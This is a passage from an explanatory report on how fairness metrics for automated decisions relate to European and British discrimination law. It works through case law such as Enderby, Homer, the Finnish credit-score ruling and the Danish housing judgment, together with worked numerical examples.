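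To meet the necessity test, an alternative must be less harmful and still achieve the defendant's aim. That may be easy to show if the labels are biased hiring decisions. It is harder if they record which borrowers repaid, because a model with equal acceptance rates might predict repayment less well. The paper relies on the view that EU discrimination law aims at substantive equality, which takes account of people's different starting points. But it acknowledges that courts have so far turned this aim into specific positive duties only in a few narrow areas.

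A developer who equalises rates by setting a lower cut-off score for women treats individual applicants differently because of their sex, which can be direct discrimination unless the rules on positive action allow it. Wachter and colleagues recommend changing the criteria instead, for example by giving less weight to career breaks where they are a poor guide to performance.

### An experiment from 2023

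Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues used CDD to examine models trained towards demographic parity on data about 7,214 criminal defendants, 48,842 adults and 124,557 law school applicants. The labels recorded whether a defendant was rearrested within two years, whether an adult earned more than $50,000 a year and whether a law school admitted the applicant. They conditioned on prior convictions, education and grade average, respectively. They trained models with constraints of different strengths, repeated the training ten times on different samples and averaged the results.

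They expressed both metrics as ratios, with 1 meaning equality. For demographic parity, they divided the lower group's rate of favourable outcomes by the higher group's. For CDD, they divided the smaller composition share by the larger one and averaged the results across subgroups. The table compares the labels, a model trained without a constraint and a model trained with the constraint they selected:

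| Dataset and characteristic | Parity: labels | Parity: no constraint | Parity: constraint | CDD ratio: labels | CDD ratio: no constraint | CDD ratio: constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants, sex | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Defendants, race | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Incomes, sex | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Incomes, race | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.49 |
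| Law schools, sex | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Law schools, race | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

In five of the six rows, the model trained without a constraint was further from parity than its labels were. The invented example showed the same pattern, which is a good reason to measure predictions as well as training data.

The constraint improved both metrics for incomes, and for race in the law school data. Among defendants, it brought the overall rates closer together but made the CDD ratio worse. The groups had different numbers of prior convictions, so more equal overall rates required less equal treatment of people with similar records. Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues suggest that the constraint may have caused reverse discrimination, but their ratio cannot confirm this. It always divides the smaller share by the larger, so it does not show which group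 is worse off. Dividing this way also prevents opposite disparities from cancelling out. Berkeley would score 0.81 for women, mostly because department A favoured them, although its CDD is close to zero.

The gains on the income dataset came with a large loss of accuracy, which fell from 80% to between 60% and 70% as the constraint tightened. Predicting a low income for everyone would have been right 76% of the time. An employer or a bank could hardly be expected to adopt the constrained model as a less harmful way of achieving its aim.

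The results also give little indication of how a European court would decide. Only the law school labels record decisions by an institution; the others record rearrests and incomes. The researchers had no legal or subject experts to consult and described their choice of conditioning variables as arbitrary. A court would have to decide whether prior convictions legitimately explained the difference between the groups before it could rely on the CDD figures for defendants.

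## The pay of speech therapists: justification as a conditioning variable

In 1986 Pamela Enderby, a speech therapist in Britain's National Health Service, earned £10,106 a year. A clinical psychologist at a comparable level earned £12,527 and a pharmacist £14,106. Almost all speech therapists were women, and most pharmacists were men. Enderby claimed that the jobs were of equal value and that the difference in pay was sex discrimination. She was the first of hundreds of speech therapists to bring a claim under the equal value regulations of 1984, according to Gender Equalities at 50, a University of Edinburgh website.

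The speech therapist's employer, Frenchay Health Authority, offered two explanations. Separate negotiations had set the pay of each profession, and a shortage of pharmacists had pushed up their pay. Each attributes the pay gap to something other than sex, as a developer does when choosing a conditioning variable for conditional demographic disparity (CDD). The Court of Justice rejected the first explanation and accepted the second only in part.

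### Separate negotiations and a shortage of pharmacists

The British Court of Appeal asked the Court of Justice to assume that speech therapists and pharmacists did work of equal value. On that assumption, the Court of Justice (1993) held that an appreciable pay gap between a job done almost exclusively by women and one done mostly by men establishes a prima facie case, provided the statistics are significant. The national court must check that the figures cover enough people and do not reflect chance or a short-term pattern.

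Nobody had shown that either set of negotiations discriminated against women. If men and women in the same profession earned the same, conditioning on profession would leave no disparity. The Court held that the separate negotiations were not a sufficient justification for the difference in pay, because otherwise an employer could avoid equal pay law by negotiating separately for the jobs that women do.

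The shortage of pharmacists was a stronger argument. The Employment Appeal Tribunal had found that the labour market accounted for some of the pay gap between speech therapists and pharmacists, and had held that this justified the whole gap. The Court of Justice ruled that if a national court can determine precisely what proportion of the gap is due to market forces, only that proportion is justified. Enderby earned £4,000 less than the pharmacist. If the need to attract pharmacists accounted for £1,000 of that, her employer would still have to justify the other £3,000.

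If nobody can divide the gap so exactly, the national court must decide whether market forces were significant enough to justify part or all of it. An employer with vague evidence could therefore justify more of the gap than one with precise figures.

### Explained and unexplained disparity

A formula for dividing up a gap in this way comes from Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*. They are the computer scientists whose work on conditioning Wachter and colleagues later adapted, and they developed the method further in *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making* (2013). Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply to a company that is filling two kinds of job, with these invented results:

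| | Men accepted | Women accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Job X | 40 of 80 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Job Y | 4 of 20 (20%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Total | 44 of 100 (44%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

The gap in acceptance rates is 0.26. To find out how much of it the choice of job explains, one needs a benchmark for each job, meaning the rate at which it would have accepted everyone if it had treated men and women alike. Žliobaitė and colleagues use the average of the men's and women's rates, which is 50% for job X and 15% for job Y. Then

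explained disparity = the sum over all jobs of (share of men who applied for it − share of women who applied for it) × benchmark

For the two jobs this is (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.50 + (0.2 − 0.8) × 0.15, or 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21. The unexplained disparity is the remainder, 0.26 − 0.21 = 0.05.

At the benchmark rates, the company would accept 43% of the men and 22% of the women, because most men applied for the job that is easier to get. The other 5 points of the gap come from job Y, where the company accepts men at twice the rate of women.

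For the same figures, CDD is 0.076 and demographic disparity without conditioning is 0.304. The decomposition is more informative than CDD alone because it also shows how much of the gap the conditioning variable removes.

The result depends on the benchmark, however. Job X accepts both sexes at the same rate, so only the benchmark for job Y is in doubt:

| Benchmark for job Y | Explained | Unexplained |
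|---|---|---|
| Women's rate (10%) | 0.240 | 0.020 |
| Rate for all applicants (12%) | 0.228 | 0.032 |
| Average of the two rates (15%) | 0.210 | 0.050 |
| Men's rate (20%) | 0.180 | 0.080 |

Žliobaitė and colleagues justify the average by assuming that a biased manager adds some points to every man's score and takes the same number from every woman's, so the fair acceptance rate lies about halfway between the men's and women's rates. A manager who marked down women but scored men correctly would not fit this assumption.

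EU case law gives some support to using the men's rate. Weerts and colleagues cite two judgments, *Milkova* and *Cresco*, in which the Court of Justice held that the disadvantaged group should receive the advantages the other group has. By that standard, 16 women should have been accepted for job Y instead of 8, and the unexplained disparity is 0.08. The standard is easier to apply to pay or holidays than to a fixed number of vacancies, where accepting more women means accepting fewer men.

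### The full test of justification

An employer cannot justify a pay gap merely by explaining it. In *Bilka-Kaufhaus v Webers Von Hartz* (1986), the Court of Justice required that the employer's measures "correspond to a real need on the part of the undertaking" and be appropriate and necessary for achieving its objectives.

The UK Supreme Court's *Homer (Appellant) v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police (Respondent)* (2012) shows how British courts apply this test. Mr Homer, a retired detective inspector, worked as a legal adviser for a database that serves police forces. In 2005 his employer introduced a new top grade that required a law degree or an equivalent. Homer met every other condition. He was 62 when his employer turned him down in 2006, and a part-time degree would have taken at least four years, so he could not have finished one before he was due to retire at 65.

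The employer argued that Homer was disadvantaged by his approaching retirement, not his age, and should be compared with anyone else about to leave, for whatever reason. Everyone in that group, old or young, would have too little time to finish a degree, so the disparity would vanish. Lady Hale called the argument "too ingenious". If an employer required beards, a court following the same reasoning would compare women only with other people who could not grow one, and would find no disadvantage.

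Lady Hale then turned to justification. The employment tribunal had treated "appropriate", "necessary" and "proportionate" as interchangeable, and she explained why they are different. A measure is appropriate only if it can achieve its aim. Everyone agreed that the employer's aim of recruiting and keeping good staff was legitimate. But a degree requirement that helps with recruitment may do nothing to keep experienced people who joined under the old rules. Similarly, a pay scale based on age is not an appropriate way to reward experience if it ignores how much experience people have.

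Even an appropriate measure must not go further than is reasonably necessary. Whether it does depends partly on the alternatives, such as a clause exempting staff who joined before the change. The tribunal must also weigh for itself the harm to the affected group against the importance of the aim, and it is not enough that a reasonable employer might have thought the rule justified. Homer kept his job but lost the benefits of the top grade, including a probable increase in his pension.

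The Supreme Court sent the case back, and the tribunal found that the requirement was not justified, according to Brightmine, an information service for HR managers. Homer seems to have been the only person affected, so there were no group figures to calculate a metric from. Lady Hale noted that the current definition of indirect discrimination was intended to remove the need for statistical comparisons where no statistics might exist.

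### What conditioning leaves out

The figure of 0.21 is relevant to the first part of an employer's defence because it measures how much of the gap disappears when one compares applicants for the same job. It does not show why the company accepts so few applicants for job Y, or whether it has a legitimate reason.

It also doesn't show whether the selection method is appropriate. A company that uses a scoring program would probably point to the program's accuracy on test data. Weerts and colleagues accept that a court might regard accuracy as a justification, but warn that it is a poor measure of effectiveness if the labels are biased. A program may also become less accurate when the applicants or the jobs change.

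Showing that a rule is necessary requires comparing it with rules the employer did not adopt. Suppose a company hires only graduates, and 60% of male applicants but 40% of female applicants have a degree. A practical test might identify equally good staff with a gap of only 5 percentage points. Conditioning on having a degree makes the disparity disappear whether or not such a test exists. To address necessity, a developer would have to build several versions of a system and compare their performance and disparities. Weerts and colleagues write that if a less discriminatory version achieves the same aim, EU law requires its use.

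For systems that leave uncertain cases to a human, *Unequal Uncertainty* suggests alternatives such as recalibrating the scores or setting different thresholds for different groups. An organisation could reply that these would be too slow or would interfere with its aim. Different thresholds may also lead to a new discrimination claim. In *Homer*, Lord Mance pointed out that an exception only for staff close to retirement could discriminate against younger colleagues with the same experience. Exempting everyone who joined before the degree requirement would avoid this problem, because the exemption would apply regardless of age.

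The decomposition also fits pay better than selection. A court can order an employer to pay £3,000 of a £4,000 difference, but it can't declare a degree requirement partly lawful because a conditioning variable explains 0.21 of a gap of 0.26, or 81%. In *Homer*, Lady Hale held that the employer had to justify the criterion rather than its discriminatory effect. The tribunal still considers the size of the effect when it weighs the harm against the aim.

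### Who has to prove the explanation

If a woman challenges only the selection for job Y, conditioning on the job gives the right pool. But suppose she challenges a single program that scores all 200 applicants and uses the job they applied for as an input. She can then point to acceptance rates of 44% for men and 18% for women. If the underlying rates were equal, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in ten thousand times. The company then has to justify the program, including its use of that input.

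Conditioning on the job before measuring the disparity would leave her with much weaker evidence. The only remaining difference is in job Y, where the program accepted 4 of 20 men and 8 of 80 women, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size. She might lose before the company had to explain anything, because measuring the disparity this way takes part of the company's defence for granted.

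The order matters most when evidence is missing. Once the burden of proof has shifted to the company, the company loses if it cannot show why the job should count. If the claimant has to start from the conditional figure, she bears the risk of missing evidence instead.

Whoever chooses the conditioning variable can manipulate the result. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), a survey of fairness metrics, warns that conditioning gives a decision-maker "a tool to game the system" and recommends leaving the choice of variable to legal or subject experts.

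### Variables shaped by past discrimination

A conditioning variable can itself be the result of discrimination. Weerts and colleagues give the example of an employer who uses recruits' past salaries to set their new pay. Suppose the employer pays everyone 5% more than they earned before, and the women previously earned £30,000 and the men £36,000. The women now earn £31,500 and the men £37,800. Men and women with the same past salary get the same new pay, but the gap between the two groups has continued into the new jobs and grown from £6,000 to £6,300. Weerts and colleagues think such a rule could be indirect sex discrimination.

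Working hours are a harder case. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) accepts them as an explanation for differences in monthly pay, but does not accept being a husband or a wife as one. Žliobaitė and colleagues use the same examples. In the American income dataset they studied, women worked an average of 36.4 hours a week and men 42.4. Working fewer hours can justify lower monthly pay without justifying exclusion from a pension scheme. But a rule that excludes part-timers from one, like the rule in *Bilka-Kaufhaus*, also leaves no disparity between women and men who work the same hours.

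Prices can raise the same problem. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) describes how the American tutoring company Princeton Review charged different prices in different neighbourhoods. People in areas with many residents of Asian descent paid more, though the company presumably did not intend this. If everyone in a neighbourhood pays the same price, conditioning on neighbourhood removes the disparity, even though neighbourhood determines the price.

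Žliobaitė and colleagues also show that equal treatment within each subgroup can still leave discrimination in place. Suppose the company trains a model on its past decisions about jobs X and Y, without data on sex, and the model learns only the overall acceptance rate for each job. It accepts 50% of applicants for job X and 12% of those for job Y, whatever their sex, so CDD is zero. But the rate for job Y is low partly because past managers rejected so many women, who were most of its applicants. If the benchmark is the average of men's and women's past acceptance rates for that job, the rate should be 15%. The model accepts 42.4% of the men and 19.6% of the women overall, a gap of 22.8 points, of which the choice of job explains only 21. The remaining 1.8 points arise because past discrimination against women lowered the rate that the model now applies to everyone seeking job Y, most of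 whom are women. Žliobaitė and colleagues therefore require the model to meet the benchmark rate as well as to treat men and women equally within each job.

This correction assumes that the past decisions contain direct discrimination based on sex but no hidden discrimination through other variables. If the company had steered women towards job Y, or made the job harder to get because women wanted it, the formula would wrongly count the resulting disparity as explained.

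### Extreme proportions at Air Nostrum

A claimant must sometimes meet certain legal conditions before the employer has to justify anything. In equal pay claims, the workers compared must do the same work or work of equal value. In *Enderby* the courts assumed that they did. The Court of Justice decided *Air Nostrum & Ors* (2024) on this condition.

Air Nostrum, a Spanish airline, gave cabin crew much lower daily allowances than pilots for work-trip expenses other than travel and accommodation. The Spanish court cited studies showing that 94% of cabin crew were women and 93.71% of pilots were men, which means 6.29% of pilots were women. If cabin crew are the disadvantaged group and pilots the advantaged group, demographic disparity is 0.94 − 0.0629, or about 0.88, close to its maximum of 1.

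The Spanish court had assumed that the allowances were working conditions and that the value of the work did not matter, because everyone has to eat on a work trip, whatever their job. But the Court of Justice classified the allowances as pay, because the employer gave them in cash in connection with the job. EU law prohibits a difference in pay between women and men only where they do the same work or work of equal value. The judges held that the work of pilots and cabin crew was not of equal value, because of the training and responsibilities involved, so there was no indirect discrimination.

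As in *Enderby*, separate collective agreements covered the two groups. The Court did not have to decide whether the separate agreements could justify the difference, because the claim had already failed. Its Advocate General had treated the allowances as working conditions and recommended finding discrimination. The Court and the Advocate General used the same percentages but disagreed about whether the comparison should include the value of the work.

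### Can the choice be left to the courts?

Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues, who support CDD, follow Wachter and colleagues in writing that courts should choose the variable in each case. They see this as an advantage because it lets the metric reflect the facts of a dispute. A court could look at the overall disparity first, shift the burden of proof, and then use the conditional figure to assess the employer's explanation. It could also reject a variable, as the Court of Justice did with separate negotiations in *Enderby*.

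This is a good answer for evidence in a trial, provided that the court also sees the unconditional figures. It is less helpful to a developer, who has to choose a conditioning variable before there is a case and may train a model to reduce CDD. Enderby brought her claim in 1986, and the Court of Justice did not rule on the explanations for her pay until 1993. Also, a court can condition only on recorded information.

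Weerts and colleagues doubt that any metric can settle the matter. Their paper is subtitled "Or Why the Law is not a Decision Tree". A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next step, and they accept that a statute can be written partly in this form, as rules and exceptions. But equality law requires people in similar situations to be treated alike, and that principle does not define which similarities matter. A fairness metric has to include a definition. Equalised odds treats people with the same label as similar, while CDD lets the user choose. Judges make such choices too, and Weerts and colleagues criticise the Court of Justice for doing so inconsistently and often without stating its reasons.

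One of their examples, *YS v NK*, concerned a law that reduced certain large pensions, which more men than women had. Advocate General Kokott, who advised the Court, attributed this to men's higher pay and their greater share of management jobs. Because the law did not make the economic inequality between the sexes worse, she thought it needed less justification. Under demographic disparity, a disadvantage of that size would count the same whether it affected men or women.

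Weerts and colleagues conclude that legal compliance cannot be reduced to a single metric or threshold. Developers should ask why a particular distribution of benefits is right and who should bear the burden of inequality. Judges' reasoning is still constrained. The Supreme Court sent *Homer* back because the tribunal had failed to ask the right questions in a structured way. A developer can answer many of the same questions before using a system by recording its purpose, the reason for each conditioning variable and the alternatives tested.

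## The Finnish credit score: direct discrimination whatever the proportions

In July 2015 a Finnish man in his thirties tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the lender, Svea Ekonomi AB, refused him. Neither the lender's records nor the national credit file showed any missed payments, and the lender did not ask about his income. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, his score came from his sex, age, first language and place of residence.

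The applicant complained to Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. On 21 March 2018 the tribunal ruled against the lender. *Algorithms in credit scoring*, published by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, describes the tribunal's finding as "direct multiple discrimination", meaning direct discrimination on several grounds at once. Unlike the claimants in *Seymour-Smith* and *Essop*, the applicant did not have to show how a rule affected a whole group, because the lender had given him fewer points for being a man.

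### Points for belonging to a group

The scoring system awarded points based on how common bad credit records were in each group, according to population statistics. Suppose that 8% of men and 5% of women have a bad record (these figures are invented). Every man then gets fewer points than a woman whose other details are the same, even if he has never missed a payment.

The applicant also lost points for speaking Finnish rather than Swedish and for living in a sparsely populated area. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman, or if his first language had been Swedish.

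Svea Ekonomi argued that Finnish law allows different treatment if it is based on legislation, has an acceptable aim and uses proportionate means. Sargeant and Magnusson report that the tribunal accepted the aim, because the law requires lenders to check creditworthiness, but held that such a check concerns "an individual's credit behaviour, credit history, income level and assets". The lender could have used income, debts, spending or the type of employment contract.

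The tribunal had a different objection to each of the four variables:

- **Sex:** EU law forbids its use as an actuarial factor in financial services. Until 2012 insurers could set different premiums for men and women if reliable data supported the difference, but the Court of Justice ended that exception in *Test-Achats* (2011). Men do default more often than women, according to AlgorithmWatch, but this did not help the lender.
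- **First language:** Scoring by language amounted in practice to "segregation on ethnic lines". It put Finnish speakers below Swedish speakers and also disadvantaged ethnic minorities.
- **Place of residence:** The lender had no evidence that general data about an area proved anything about one resident's ability to repay.
- **Age:** The tribunal accepted that a lender might legitimately consider age when assessing young people with a short credit history, but not in the way Svea Ekonomi had used it.

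Taken literally, the tribunal's demand for individual assessment would rule out most credit scoring. A missed payment lowers a score because other people who missed payments often went on to miss more. But a payment record describes something the applicant did. On AlgorithmWatch's narrower reading of the ruling, a lender may calculate a score for someone without a credit history but may not base the credit decision on that score alone.

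The tribunal prohibited the practice and set a fine of €100,000, payable only if the company disobeyed. The Finnish broadcaster MTV Uutiset reported that the company had six months to comply. Svea Ekonomi's country manager objected that no outside body should define its credit criteria, but the company did not appeal. In 2019 Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman, acting on a separate complaint, found that the same lender could not use a fixed upper age limit to assess creditworthiness (EDPB, *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*, 2019).

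Only part of the ruling would carry over to other countries. EU discrimination law does not cover age in financial services, and it covers language only through its link with ethnic origin. In Britain, an exception in the *Equality Act* lets financial firms use age. A newer EU consumer credit directive, 2023/2225, forbids discrimination on more grounds, including age and language, though lenders may still offer different terms if objective criteria justify them.

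Some credit scores still use sex. In *Soo kui demograafilise tunnuse kasutamise lubatavus krediidiriski hindamisel* (2026), Estonia's equality commissioner examined a credit-scoring company whose model, according to a complainant who had worked on it, gave women higher scores. The company said the data supported this and that it made no credit decisions itself. The commissioner replied that the scores affected people's access to credit and that the law does not allow lenders to distinguish between men and women when assessing creditworthiness.

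### Direct discrimination with no disparity

Direct discrimination also requires a comparison, but with another person in a comparable situation. Weerts and colleagues explain that EU law lets a claimant construct a hypothetical comparator if no real one exists. This is easy with a scoring program, because one can change "man" to "woman", leave everything else the same, and run the program again.

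A group metric can miss what this test reveals. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a lender that scores their payment history and accepts anyone with at least 50 points:

| Points for payment history | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 30 |
| 45 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 30 | 50 |

The lender then adds 10 points to every woman's score. It accepts the 50 men who have 60 points and the 50 women who started with 60 or 45. Both acceptance rates are 50%, so demographic disparity is zero. But the lender has rejected 20 men with 45 points whom it would have accepted if they had been women. Each of them can claim direct discrimination, and the lender cannot rely on the equal acceptance rates as a defence.

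Conditional demographic disparity, with payment history as the conditioning variable, would reveal the problem here, because among applicants with 45 points the lender accepts every woman and no man. But this measure can also miss direct discrimination. Suppose half the men and half the women at each level of payment history live in towns, and the lender gives the extra 10 points to women in towns and to men in the countryside. Among applicants with 45 points it now accepts half the women and half the men, so the conditional disparity is also zero, even though every decision in that subgroup depends on the applicant's sex.

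The 30 men with 30 points are in a different position, because the lender would have rejected them even if they had been women. They could still complain if a lower score meant a higher interest rate. Sargeant and Magnusson point out that UK law has no general ban on considering a protected characteristic and no guidance on using one in automated decisions. They think a model that uses sex may be lawful if nobody receives less favourable treatment as a result.

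### Rules that stand in for a characteristic

Deleting the sex column does not always prevent direct discrimination, because courts treat some other criteria as equivalent to sex. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of state pension age swim free. The pension age was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, so she swam free and he paid 75p. The council wanted to help people living on a pension. The House of Lords still held, by three votes to two, that it had discriminated directly, because Mr James would have got in free but for his sex.

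Across the whole population, pension status was a poor predictor of sex, because everyone under 60 paid and everyone 65 or over swam free. But from 60 to 64, women swam free and men paid, so pension status matched sex exactly. A model can contain a proxy of this kind even if none of its inputs is strongly correlated with sex, because several inputs together may identify the sex of some applicants with certainty.

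Ethnic origin rarely has an exact proxy. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had installed meters in a mainly Roma district on concrete pylons, six or seven metres up, too high for customers to read. Elsewhere it installed them at about 1.7 metres. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering. The complainant, Anelia Nikolova, ran a shop in the district but was not Roma, so living or working there was not an exact proxy for being Roma.

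The Court of Justice nevertheless held that the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most of the district's inhabitants. Nikolova could rely on this rule because she suffered the same treatment as her neighbours. According to training material from ERA, the Academy of European Law, the company could rebut a presumption of discrimination only by showing that the practice was in no way based on the fact that mainly Roma people lived there.

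The result was different in *Jyske Finans* (2017), where a Danish lender asked for extra proof of identity from customers born outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association. The Court found no direct discrimination, because country of birth is not inseparably linked to ethnic origin and one cannot presume that each country has only one ethnic group.

In principle, a lender that uses postcodes because they predict repayment has a neutral rule, which it may try to justify, while a lender that marks down a postcode because of who lives there discriminates directly. The two lenders could use identical scores, so no metric calculated from the scores could be used to distinguish them.

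### Do many algorithms discriminate directly?

In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022), Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue that lawyers have relied too heavily on indirect discrimination when analysing biased software. The distinction matters because defendants can rarely justify direct discrimination.

Part of their argument concerns proxies as close as the one in *James*. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting program that marked down CVs containing the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. Every graduate of a women's college is a woman, although most women did not attend one. Pregnancy, which courts treat as equivalent to sex, has the same one-way link to being a woman.

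Under British law, a manager's decision is direct discrimination if unconscious prejudice influenced it. Adams-Prassl and colleagues argue that if managers gave women lower ratings because of their sex, and a program learns to reproduce those ratings, the program's decisions can be direct discrimination too.

Both parts of the argument have limits. Few of the patterns a model learns track a protected characteristic as closely as attendance at a women's college does. Career breaks and part-time work are more common among women, but many men also take breaks or work part-time, and courts have analysed such criteria as indirect discrimination since *Bilka-Kaufhaus*. In *Essop*, Lady Hale similarly distinguished a test that every minority candidate fails from one that many pass.

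To prove direct discrimination when the training data is prejudiced, a rejected woman would have to connect the prejudice of the managers who gave the ratings to her own score, although the model has combined their ratings with thousands of others. Those managers may have left the company years before, and the people who now use the program may know nothing about them. If she had the group figures, she could challenge the same program as indirect discrimination under *Essop* without explaining the scores.

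Sargeant and Magnusson side with Adams-Prassl and colleagues. They reply that courts already establish the reasons for complicated human decisions, which can be even more opaque than a program's.

*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), a later paper by Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth with Hilde Weerts, proposes a test for proxies. The test is whether a model has information inseparably linked to the characteristic (proxy capacity) and whether it uses that information (proxy use). This fits *James* well, and the case for treating exact proxies as direct discrimination is strong. It is much less certain whether prejudice in old ratings can make a new decision directly discriminatory. When Sargeant and Magnusson wrote, they knew of no reported UK judgment on algorithmic discrimination in a setting like the Finnish one.

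### A proportion inside the rule: Denmark's housing law

Proportions were evidence about a rule in the earlier cases, but a Danish law on public housing made a proportion part of the rule itself. The law requires plans to reduce the share of public family homes in "transformation areas" (formerly "hard ghetto areas") by 2030. A transformation area is one that has problems with unemployment, crime, education or income, and where "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" have made up more than 50% of residents for five years. Western countries include the EU states, the UK, the United States and Australia. Under such plans, landlords in Slagelse and Copenhagen ended or were going to end leases.

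Tenants sued, and a Danish court referred the case to the Court of Justice. In February 2025 its Advocate General concluded that the division between Western and non-Western is based on ethnic origin and that the law discriminates directly (The Brussels Times, *Forced integration of migrants in Denmark can be discrimination, European court rules*, 2025). On 18 December 2025 the judges left that question to the Danish court.

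According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), ethnic origin depends on a set of factors, including nationality, religion, language and background. Country of birth alone does not establish it, as in *Jyske Finans*. But a criterion that covers many ethnic origins can still be inseparably linked to ethnic origin, and a law's preparatory documents can help to show this. Dagmar Schiek, a professor of EU law quoted by Courthouse News, criticised the judges for again avoiding a clear definition.

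Under the operative part of the judgment, reproduced in FRA's *CJEU Case C-417/23 / Judgment* (2025), a law must be based on the ethnic origin of most of an area's inhabitants to be direct discrimination, and it must treat all the inhabitants less favourably than those of comparable areas below the 50% line. A greater risk of losing one's home can count as less favourable treatment.

This comparison is between areas, and comparing ethnic groups can give a very different result. Suppose two estates each have 1,000 residents and the same social problems, but 510 residents count as non-Western on the first estate and 490 on the second. The first estate's landlord ends the leases of a tenth of its residents, chosen at random, which on average affects 51 non-Western residents and 49 others. Across both estates, 5.1% of non-Western residents and 4.9% of the others lose their homes. The disparity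 is negligible, yet the first estate's ethnic make-up is the only reason anyone has to leave. Comparing the two groups across Denmark would show a much larger gap, because most of the others live in areas the law does not affect.

If the Danish court found no direct discrimination, it would have to consider indirect discrimination. The Court of Justice told it that, when assessing justification, it should ask whether Denmark pursues social cohesion consistently when the law spares areas that differ only in having fewer "non-Western" residents.

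Denmark's Supreme Court has since ruled in a case about another estate, Nøjsomhed in Helsingør. In January 2020 the housing association told tenants in seven stairwells that they would have to move, as part of a plan to get the estate off the government's list. On 23 November 2026 the court held that this was not direct discrimination and that the evidence did not establish indirect discrimination, according to Jyllands-Posten's *Højesteret* (2026). The Luxembourg judgment had left both questions to national judges.

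A developer could copy the structure of the Danish rule without meaning to by giving a model census data on the ethnic make-up of each applicant's neighbourhood. The model would then treat applicants according to their neighbours' ethnic origin, regardless of their own.

### Different cut-offs for men and women

The lender that adds 10 points to women's scores could be trying to equalise its acceptance rates. Without the extra points it would accept 50% of men and 30% of women, a demographic disparity of 0.21, and might face a claim of indirect discrimination. Adding 10 points is the same as lowering the cut-off for women from 50 to 40, and removes the disparity by treating 20 men less favourably because of their sex.

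In the *JFS* case (2009), about a Jewish school's admissions policy, Lady Hale held that UK law allows no justification for direct race discrimination, "however benign the motives of the people involved". A developer who wants different cut-offs therefore needs an exception. The main one is positive action, which covers measures to help a disadvantaged or under-represented group.

EU law permits positive action within limits the Court of Justice set in three cases about public employment. In *Kalanke* (1995) it rejected a rule in the German city-state of Bremen that gave women automatic preference over equally qualified men wherever women held fewer than half the posts. In *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a similar preference because the rule allowed an exception when reasons specific to an individual man favoured him. In *Abrahamsson* (2000) it rejected a Swedish rule that let a university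 appoint a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man.

A lower cut-off for women in hiring is hard to reconcile with any of the three rulings. It would accept a woman with 41 points and reject a man with 49, as in *Abrahamsson*. If a man and a woman had 45 points each, it would automatically prefer the woman, as in *Kalanke*, and nobody would consider reasons specific to that man unless a person reviewed the program's result.

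In Britain, section 159 of the *Equality Act* lets an employer favour a candidate from a disadvantaged or under-represented group only if that candidate is "as qualified as" the other. The step must be proportionate, and the employer must not have a policy of favouring the group. A cut-off written into a program to favour the group would very likely count as such a policy.

Employers cannot easily avoid the condition by calling more candidates equal. Cheshire Police treated everyone who passed its interview as equally qualified, then used positive action to choose among them. Matthew Furlong, a white heterosexual man whom the force rejected, won his claim in an employment tribunal in 2019. The force had set its threshold so low that it treated candidates as equal despite real differences between them. A company that sorted scores into a few wide bands and preferred women within each band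 would risk losing a similar claim.

Section 158 covers other kinds of positive action, including in services such as lending, and does not require equal qualifications. The measure must still be a proportionate way of helping people overcome a disadvantage, meeting their different needs or increasing their participation. Advertising loans to women or helping them apply would meet this test more easily than a permanent bonus in a credit score.

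None of this prevents a developer from recording sex to measure a model's effects, or from changing the criteria for everyone, for example by counting rent payments if the score undervalues people who have never had a loan.

### Conditional estimation parity

Equal acceptance rates may also be the wrong target if the groups really differ in risk. Sargeant and Magnusson propose comparing a model's errors instead. They write *x*ₗ for the features a decision-maker may legitimately use, such as income and debts, and *x*ₚ for the protected characteristic. For each person, the error is

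*ε* = predicted probability − true probability

In lending this would be the probability of default. Conditional estimation parity requires that

E[*ε* | *x*ₚ, *x*ₗ] = E[*ε* | *x*ₗ]

where E means the average. Among people with the same legitimate features, the average error for each protected group should equal the average error for everyone. The developer tries to minimise the absolute difference between the two sides, which Sargeant and Magnusson call *ω*.

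Suppose that equal numbers of men and women have the same income and debts, but that the men's true risk of default is 6% and the women's is 4%. Two models give these results:

| | Men | Women | *ω* |
|---|---|---|---|
| True risk | 6% | 4% | |
| Model A predicts | 5% | 5% | |
| Model A's error | −1 point | +1 point | 1 point |
| Model B predicts | 7% | 5% | |
| Model B's error | +1 point | +1 point | 0 |

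Model A satisfies conditional statistical parity because it gives men and women with the same finances the same prediction. It fails conditional estimation parity because it overestimates the women's risk and underestimates the men's. Model B overestimates both by the same amount, so it satisfies conditional estimation parity. If men and women with the same finances had the same true risk, the two conditions would be equivalent, since any difference in predictions would be a difference in error.

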